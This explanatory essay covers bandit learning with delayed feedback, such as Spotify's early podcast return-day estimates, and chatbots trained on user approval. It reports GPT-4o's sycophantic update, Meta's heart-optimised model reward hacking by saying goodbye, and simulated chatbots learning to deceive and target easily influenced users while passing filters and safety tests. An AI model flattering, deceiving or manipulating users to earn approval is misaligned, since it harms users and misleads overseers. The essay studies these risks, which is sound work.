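The model of return days can't be trained on a new show until the show has a complete 60-day record, so it has to use a default value in the meantime. If the system delayed all data by the same fixed time, as Microsoft's bandit service does, it would recommend new shows without any evidence for 60 days.

The usual alternative is a surrogate, an early signal that stands in for the later outcome. Medical researchers may judge a drug by its effect on blood pressure because waiting for heart attacks takes too long. A surrogate is a safe replacement if the treatment affects the later outcome only through it. A drug that lowers blood pressure but damages the heart in some other way would look effective and still harm patients. For a podcast, one possible surrogate is whether the listener comes back the next day, but this would undervalue a good weekly show,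 which has no new episode by then.

McDonald, Maystre and colleagues (2023), in *Impatient Bandits*, avoid choosing between the two by using each listener's record as it grows. Their method has five steps:

1. The researchers fit a statistical model to older shows with complete records. It captures the average pattern of return days ($\mu$), how shows differ from that pattern ($\Sigma$) and how listeners differ from the average for their show ($V$).
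2. Each new show starts with the average pattern and a lot of uncertainty.
3. Every day, the algorithm adds what the show's listeners have done so far and revises the expected pattern for all 59 days, including those still to come.
4. It adds up the daily values to get a probability distribution for the show's average number of return days.
5. Thompson sampling uses these distributions to choose which show to recommend.

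If $z$ is one listener's record and the algorithm has seen its first $\ell$ days, the third step is

$$\mu'=\mu+\Sigma_{:,1:\ell}\big(\Sigma_{1:\ell,1:\ell}+V_{1:\ell,1:\ell}\big)^{-1}\big(z_{1:\ell}-\mu_{1:\ell}\big).$$

The last bracket is the difference between what the listener did and what the model expected. The matrices determine how much that difference changes the forecast for each of the other days. If earlier shows with a busy first week also had a busy second month, a busy first week raises the forecast for the second month.

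### An early estimate revised

This invented example uses single numbers in place of the matrices. Older shows average 3.5 return days, with a standard deviation of 1.5 between shows. Listeners to a new podcast about a football tournament return often during the first ten days, then lose interest when the tournament ends. At each stage, the algorithm projects a 59-day total from the records so far and combines it with the average for older shows. If the projection has a typical error of $s$, its weight is $1.5^2/(1.5^2+s^2)$.

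| Days observed | Projected total | Typical error | Weight of projection | Revised estimate | Chance of beating show B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0% | 3.5 ± 1.5 | 38% |
| 10 | 6.5 | 1.5 | 50% | 5.0 ± 1.1 | 80% |
| 30 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 90% | 3.05 ± 0.5 | 8% |

The last column is the chance that Thompson sampling picks the new podcast over an established show B, whose estimate stays at 4.0 ± 0.5. The algorithm recommends the podcast fairly often at first because its value is so uncertain. After ten days the podcast looks better than B, but the algorithm's estimate has moved only halfway towards the projection, and by day 30 the algorithm has almost stopped recommending it. A learner that used only data from the first ten days would have kept recommending the podcast.

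### Waiting, guessing and updating

McDonald and colleagues tested the method on 8.77 million listening records from Spotify. They fitted the model to 200 shows from late 2021 and ran the algorithms on 200 shows from early 2022. Whenever an algorithm recommended a show, the simulation drew the record of a real listener who had discovered that show. The algorithms searched for shows with wide appeal and did not tailor recommendations to individual listeners.

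The researchers compared four learners, all of which used Thompson sampling:

| Learner | Feedback used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed | Complete records only, after 60 days | Chose almost blindly for the first 60 days |
| Day two | Whether the listener returned the next day | Did well for a month, then stopped improving |
| Progressive | Each day's activity as it happened | Came close to the oracle |
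| Oracle | The complete record, immediately | Did best, but is impossible in practice |

The day-two learner quickly settled on a small group of shows that were not the best. Data from more listeners could not have corrected this, because the learner was accurately estimating the wrong quantity. The delayed learner had an accurate reward but nothing to learn from for two months.

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the same work, adds a changing catalogue. The algorithms choose among 60 shows, and every day a new show replaces the oldest. A show therefore disappears at about the time its first complete record arrives, so the delayed learner can hardly ever use what it has learned. The delayed learner did no better than the day-two learner, and the progressive learner had less than half the regret of either.

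### How much the first days reveal

McDonald and colleagues report that, with enough listeners, the first eight days of activity explain half of the variation between shows in average return days, and the first month explains 95%. Recommending a show to more people speeds up learning its average only up to a point, because the remaining uncertainty is about days that haven't happened yet.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a bound on regret. They define the value of progressive feedback, $\mathrm{VoPF}$, as the amount by which incomplete records reduce uncertainty about a show's true average reward. The bound for a learner that waits is then multiplied by $e^{-\mathrm{VoPF}}$ (plus a small rounding error). In their model, if no complete record has arrived and the incomplete ones explain a share $v$ of the variation between shows, this factor is

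$$e^{-\mathrm{VoPF}}=\sqrt{1-v}.$$

With the figures above, the factor is 0.71 after eight days and 0.22 after a month. These values assume unlimited listeners for every show, so a real service would gain less. In simulations with artificial data, the reduction in regret closely matched the theory.

The method depends on listening patterns from older shows applying to new ones. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the fitted model with one that contained no information from older shows, the progressive learner did only about as well as the delayed one. It had the same early data but no information about how those data related to later listening. A new format with unfamiliar listening patterns could cause a similar problem, at least until its own records are complete.

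Spotify also tested the idea in a two-month experiment involving hundreds of millions of users. The control group received rankings from the earlier model, which learned only from complete records, and the treatment group's rankings also used incomplete records. Zhang and colleagues report substantial improvements, and Spotify adopted the method. However, the live version always ranked shows by their estimated score and did not deliberately explore. The experiment therefore supports predicting return days early, but it did not test combining those predictions with Thompson sampling.

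### Long-term rewards at other services

Other companies have chosen different substitutes for long-term satisfaction. Maystre and colleagues mention a large video streaming service that trained its recommender on five measures, including the diversity of what people watched and whether they returned to the same topics. Researchers at YouTube optimised total viewing time until the end of a session, which includes what people watch after the first click but not what they watch on later visits.

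The *Boston Globe* used a surrogate for customer retention to decide who should receive promotional discounts. According to Zhang and colleagues, its method combines several short-term outcomes into a prediction of retention and treats that prediction as a perfect surrogate. Spotify's model instead tracks the uncertainty in its early predictions, so it can continue to test a show that has started badly.

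### Comparisons that arrive late

Feedback on a choice between two options can also be delayed, for example when a human judge takes days to reply. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies a dueling bandit that waits up to $M$ rounds for each answer and treats later answers as lost. A comparison gives no information until the answer arrives, so the bandit can't use partial data to predict the result, as it could with a podcast listener's early record.

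Their solution adapts inverse propensity scoring. If a share $\rho$ of answers arrives in time, the algorithm counts each recorded win for the first option as $1/\rho$ wins. Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer the first option and 80% of answers arrive in time. The algorithm records 48 wins and counts each as 1.25, which restores the total of 60.

In this example, ignoring the missing answers would also work, since 48 of the 80 recorded answers is 60%. The model assumes that delays are unrelated to people's preferences. If they are related, neither approach is enough. Suppose 90% of the people who prefer the first option answer in time, but only half of the others do. The algorithm then receives 54 wins out of 74 answers, and both methods estimate support for the first option at 73%.

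Wang and colleagues prove that regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than about $(M/\rho)\sqrt T$, with further factors for the difficulty of the problem. The bound is less useful for a busy service, where a wait of several weeks could cover millions of rounds. In experiments, their algorithms had lower regret than versions that ignored missing answers or filled them in with the model's own predictions. The tests used synthetic data and 29 tasks of finding a good prompt for a language model. The researchers scored the prompts by accuracy, so the experiments don't show how real people's delays affect learning.

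### What a return visit can't show

Counting return days reduces the reward for a misleading title. If 30% of listeners try a misleadingly titled show and none come back, it scores 0.30. A show that only 10% try scores 0.60 if they return on five days. But the first listen still counts, so the misleading show would rank above one with a 5% chance of a first listen and four expected return days, which scores only 0.25.

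The reward can also undervalue shows that people enjoy and finish. Someone who listens to a six-part history series over a weekend returns on only one day, but may value the series more than a daily news podcast that can bring them back 59 times.

Maystre and colleagues hypothesize that recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction by helping people form listening habits. Their tests show that better recommendations can create such habits. But all the results in the table above measure listening, so they can't show whether people were glad to have formed these habits.

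This matters most for people who keep returning out of habit to something they wish they used less, a case the two-selves model leaves out. Someone who plays an infuriating political podcast every morning and wishes they could stop generates as much reward as someone who loves the show. The progressive learner would also count such a podcast as a success within weeks and recommend it to more people.

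Subtracting the listening that would have happened anyway leaves the return visits that a recommendation caused, but these may include the start of an unwanted habit. A longer measurement period would help with listeners who eventually give up the show, but it would increase the reward from those who can't. To tell these listeners apart from satisfied ones, Spotify would need evidence other than listening. For example, it could ask frequent listeners whether they would like to hear the show less often.

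## Chatbots trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down

A chatbot user can press thumbs-up within seconds of reading a response, whereas Spotify needs two months to collect the full reward for a recommendation. In bandit terms, the context is the conversation so far, the action is the response, and the reward is the user's rating or a model's prediction of it. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on such ratings to the training of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It withdrew the new version within days because the model had become more sycophantic, meaning that its responses gave users what they wanted to hear rather than accurate information or good advice.

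### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which Expansión's *¿La IA te dice lo que quieres oír* (2026) dates to 29 April 2025, attributes the episode to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, describes the training and the decision to launch.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several rewards at once, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the responses. The April version combined several changes, including an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward, which had limited sycophancy.

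An extra reward can do this even if the primary reward stays the same. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. The primary reward gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs reward has a share $w$ of the total weight, the flattering answer scores higher when

$$0.6(1-w)+0.9w>0.8(1-w)+0.5w,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w>\tfrac13.$$

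Raising the weight from 0.3 to 0.4 would reverse which answer the training favours.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but their concerns were about tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and OpenAI had no pre-launch test for it. The company launched the update despite the testers' concerns because of the positive signals from users.

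OpenAI's A/B tests were weak evidence that the model's advice had improved. They count thumbs ratings, choices between two responses and usage, and a model trained to earn thumbs-up should earn more of them whether or not its advice is better. The tests therefore partly measured the new reward again instead of checking it independently.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. The model flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

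OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before each launch, give more weight to testers' judgement and sometimes try new versions on volunteers first. In its first account, it promised to change the reward so that feedback would heavily weight long-term satisfaction.

Neither account establishes that the thumbs reward caused the problem. OpenAI tested each change separately, found that each looked beneficial, and then released them all together. The company calls its explanation an "early assessment". It published no weights, no measurements of sycophancy before and after the update, and no comparison with a version that lacked the thumbs reward. Memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI had seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases.

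Sycophancy may also come from the text on which models first train. Enrique Cortés-Rello, an AI specialist interviewed by Expansión, attributes it to this text because people like to please one another and their writing reflects this. That could explain why chatbots flatter people at all, but it doesn't easily explain why one update made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic.

Later models appear to be less sycophantic. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, OpenAI has retired GPT-4o and says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. A study from City University of New York and King's College London reported that GPT-5.2 was substantially safer than GPT-4o, and the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs. Digital Trends also reports at least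 13 lawsuits over alleged harm from GPT-4o. These concern the model in general, and the allegations don't prove that it caused the harm.

Some flattery may be harder to notice. In TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it agreed "with part of that". When she claimed the opposite in a new conversation, it answered "Broadly, yes". This is only anecdotal evidence, from one of five informal tests. None of these later results shows which training change made the difference.

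### Changing only the weight on approval

Meta's *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differ only in how much weight their training gave to users' approval. OpenAI's accounts include no such comparison. The measure of approval was the heart, or "Love" reaction, that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one.

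The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a response would get a heart. They combined it with two reward models based on paid annotators' judgements, one for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and one for safety (weight 0.3). In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
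|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase means about 1,280 hearts per million messages instead of 1,000. The models became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Safety scores also fell in the detailed results, which contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction of a gain of up to 28% "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

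Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely to receive one. Models optimised for hearts therefore learned to end conversations. They said "bye" more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye in turn after turn, a clear case of reward hacking. The reward model also gave low scores to justified refusals, and filtering its training data barely helped.

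The smaller gain is statistically uncertain. Han and colleagues report a p-value of 0.034 for it, but they treat every prompt as independent even though one person may send many, so the true margin of error is probably wider. The experiment also didn't measure sycophancy directly. It does show that putting more weight on approval, with nothing else changed, can increase approval while making responses less helpful.

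### What people approve of

Ratings from users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude suggest why approval can mislead. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the chatbot's, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

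The researchers then classified more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. But the share was well below average when users seemed to have acted against their values, for example by sending a message the chatbot had written and then regretting it.

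A rating can record regret only if the user already feels it when giving the rating. Someone who still believes a conspiracy theory that the chatbot confirmed has no reason to complain, and neither does someone who won't regret taking the chatbot's advice until next month.

This evidence is observational, so nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different response. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, so more thumbs-up for these conversations doesn't prove that users liked the harmful part. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and the language model that made the classifications was sometimes wrong.

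Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering answers, generated 32 responses to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Choosing from more responses neither reduced the rate of disempowering answers nor raised it substantially. The preference model didn't favour such answers, as users appeared to, but it did little to prevent them. In a similar situation, adding even a modest reward for user approval could make them more common.

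### A chatbot that learns whom to mislead

Five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a chatbot trains repeatedly on its users' ratings. They used simulated users, and the training had four steps:

1. A chatbot talks to users played by another language model. At the start, the chatbot is Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to be safe.
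2. The simulated users rate its responses.
3. An algorithm called KTO makes responses like the best-rated ones more likely and responses like the worst-rated ones less likely. KTO needs only separate good and bad examples, not comparisons, so it suits thumbs ratings.
4. The updated chatbot talks to more users, and the cycle repeats until ratings stop rising.

The table describes the four settings.

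| Setting | Why a bad response earns approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | The user wants support for a harmful habit | To encourage the habit |
| Travel booking | The user can't see that the booking failed | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky action | The user tries it, has a good experience and rates later messages highly | To leave out the dangers |
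| Political questions | The user wants agreement | To agree with extreme views |

The chatbot learned to deceive people without being told to. Its responses varied at random, users rated some of the harmful ones highly, and each update made those more common. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles, although the original model had behaved well in nearly every case outside the third setting. Larger models from Google's Gemma-2 family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar behaviour.

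In these first tests, every simulated user rewarded bad responses. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by describing some users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as people who made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

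We would expect a contextual bandit to do this because it learns a separate best action for each context. The invented approval rates below show the incentive.

| Policy | Independent users (98%) | Easily influenced users (2%) | Average approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank advice for everyone | 70% | 30% | 69.2% |
| Encouragement for everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Whichever each group prefers | 70% | 90% | 70.4% |

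Encouraging everyone would sharply lower average approval, so a chatbot that couldn't tell vulnerable users from others would give frank advice. Once it can recognise vulnerable users, misleading them raises average approval by 1.2 percentage points, which an A/B test would show as a small improvement.

### Filters and standard tests

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent this behaviour by mixing examples of safe responses into the training data. The chatbot still learned to encourage harmful habits, even when these examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Its scores on standard safety tests improved, which could give a developer false confidence.

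Their second approach used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. This often helped, but none of the four versions was best in every setting. In the therapy and political settings, the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed the filter. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but it learned to discourage people from travelling instead. For example, it asked whether someone really wanted to visit New York in this weather, which looks harmless to a model that reads only the conversation.

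Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no difference between the harmful chatbots and the original model, and they showed none when only 2% of users were easy to influence. These tests don't simulate the users whom the chatbots had learned to target. A developer could find overt cases by having a language model check responses to the kinds of users seen in training, but this check would probably miss subtle ones.

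The main limitation is that the researchers used language models in place of human users and instructed them to reward certain bad responses. The results therefore show what training does if such people exist, not how common they are or how strongly they would react. Williams and colleagues call the setting about risky actions unrealistic. They argue that even a few such people would be enough to cause the problem.

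The chatbot might also receive too few ratings from easily influenced users to learn much. If Meta's rate of 0.1% applied to ratings here, a million messages would include 20,000 to these users, who would rate only about 20 of them. But a service with hundreds of millions of users could collect far more ratings, and people who depend on a chatbot may also rate it more often than others.

Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human judgements led models to mislead real annotators about factual and coding questions. Annotators should be harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the particular annotator who will judge it.

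### How a short-sighted learner changes its users

In the therapy and political settings, each conversation had only one response, so the chatbot could not gain by planning ahead. A learner that maximises only the immediate reward can still change its users over many updates, because each new version learns from feedback given by people who have already used the previous one.

A simple model shows how. Suppose a chatbot starts by giving flattering answers 10% of the time, and users approve of them slightly more often than frank ones. Let $\pi_t$ be the share of flattering answers in version $t$, and $g_t$ the gap in approval. If each version is trained with the KL penalty described for the Reddit summaries, using the previous version as its starting policy, then

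$$\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}}{1-\pi_{t+1}}=\ln\frac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t}+\frac{g_t}{\lambda}.$$

The table uses $\lambda=0.04$ and an initial gap of 2 percentage points. In one case, users' tastes never change. In the other, they come to like what they are used to, so the gap grows by 3 points for every 10-point rise in the share of flattering answers.

| Version | Flattering answers, fixed tastes | Flattering answers, changing tastes | Approval gap, changing tastes |
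|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 2.0 points |
| 2 | 15% | 15% | 3.6 points |
| 3 | 23% | 31% | 8.4 points |
| 4 | 33% | 79% | 22.6 points |
| 5 | 45% | 99.9% | 29.0 points |

The learner makes the currently popular answers more common, which then makes them more popular, without ever predicting that tastes will change. By version 4, more than 20 points of the gap come from the chatbot's own earlier answers, but someone reading its log would see only that users strongly prefer flattery. Ashton and Franklin describe the same difficulty for recommender systems. After repeated updates, it is hard to know whether a system has learned what its users like, whether they have changed on their own, or whether the system has led them to behave in ways that increase its reward.

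The result depends on the assumption that people come to like flattery more as they receive it. If they got tired of it, the gap would shrink and the process would slow down or reverse. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) cite research showing that behaviour can create preferences as well as reflect them, but this doesn't establish that flattery has that effect. Sharma and colleagues cite a more direct finding, that talking to a sycophantic chatbot made people less willing to repair a conflict with another person. This change in users doesn't necessarily mean that they came to like flattery more.

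### Measuring the change

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compares a short-sighted learner with one that plans ahead, using simulated users whose preferences are directions on a circle. An item's value to a user is $u^\top x$, where $u$ is the user's preferred direction and $x$ is the item's direction, so it is highest when the two match. Users' preferences drift towards whatever they expect the system to offer. Users whose preferences lie in some parts of the circle choose less randomly, which lets the system get more engagement from them.

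Engagement can't reveal a harmful change, because a system that completely replaced someone's tastes would still score well if the person enjoyed the result. Carroll and colleagues therefore value the items a user chose by a second, "safe" set of preferences as well. Their measure of the change is

$$D=\sum_t \mathbb{E}\big[x_t^\top u_t-x_t^\top u_t^{\text{safe}}\big],$$

where $x_t$ is the chosen item, $u_t$ is the user's actual preference at that time and $u_t^{\text{safe}}$ is the reference. They use two references. One is the user's initial preference, and the other is the preference the user would have developed if the system had made random recommendations. The researchers call the second a "natural" preference shift.

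| System | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The system that plans ahead achieved the most engagement by moving users towards one part of the circle. The items it led them to choose had slightly negative value by their initial preferences. Removing long-term planning reduces the problem but doesn't solve it, because the short-sighted system moved users in the same way, though not as far. Its items were worth 5.71 in total by the preferences users had when they chose each one, but only 1.99 by their initial preferences.

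A penalty for departing from the two references prevented most of the change. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but engagement was about 30% lower than in the unpenalised version of the same system. The researchers also trained the penalised system on the same three values they used to judge it, which partly explains its higher total.

A company would want to know about such effects before releasing a system. Carroll and colleagues fitted a neural network to logs of what users had seen and chosen, then used it to predict how users' preferences would change under a different system. The predictions were sometimes far off, but they ranked the systems with and without a penalty in the right order. A real service couldn't check its predictions so easily, since it never observes preferences directly. The researchers also chose a simulation in which a system that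 plans ahead would have a reason to change people's preferences, and that may not be true in other settings.

### Changes that people would welcome

Preferences can change for the better. Ashton and Franklin object that a penalty based on "natural" shifts does not account for whether users want to change. One of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gradually taught him to like mushroom dishes would help him, but a penalty on unfamiliar shifts would discourage it.

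Ashton and Franklin's alternative relies on meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, which tend to be more stable. A fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could predict how a recommendation will affect a user's tastes and ask for consent before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about content.

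Franklin and colleagues add that people care how their preferences change. Someone may be happy to have learned to enjoy opera but object if a company caused this with subliminal messages. A user who becomes less anxious after weeks of a chatbot's encouraging replies might approve of both the change and the method, or might welcome the change but resent learning that the chatbot praised every idea because praise earned higher ratings.

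Asking for consent is difficult because a chatbot can influence the answer. A service would get better evidence by recording what people want from it before they use a new version. Meta-preferences can also conflict with ordinary ones, and Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override something a person strongly wants. For example, a person who vaguely wishes they liked criticism may still have good reason to ask for encouragement after a bad day.

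### Where user feedback helps

Users' ratings contain information about whether they will keep using a chatbot. Han and colleagues found that when the share of hearts a new user gave on the first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the person was still using Meta AI in the second week were 8% higher. The same increase in the share of thumbs-down was associated with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like a service may give hearts more readily.

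The reward model for hearts also predicted users' reactions well. Across ten versions of the chatbot, none of which had trained directly on hearts, its average scores correlated at 0.95 with changes in how many hearts users gave. Han and colleagues recommend using it to check new versions before release, together with separate tests of helpfulness, accuracy and safety. This is less risky than training on the scores, because a measure of approval is more reliable when the chatbot hasn't learned to exploit it. But a company that kept only the highest-scoring of many versions would still be optimising for approval, though more slowly.

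Feedback that identifies a mistake is more useful than simple approval. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. In experiments by Don-Yehiya and colleagues, users' written comments helped language models fix problems that the models often missed by themselves. But *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* found that when a strong model used feedback to rewrite a weaker model's answer, the result wasn't necessarily better than a new answer from the strong model.

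Some researchers try to learn only from reactions with a clear meaning. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) uses a language model to filter out reactions that aren't clear verdicts on the result, such as sarcasm, silence, hedging and thanks for the effort. It scores the rest from 0 for a wrong result to 100 for one that is exactly right. This could remove much of the ambiguity that made eBay's star ratings useless, but it can't correct a clear verdict that is mistaken. For example, a user may sincerely praise a chatbot that has just called their poor business plan brilliant.
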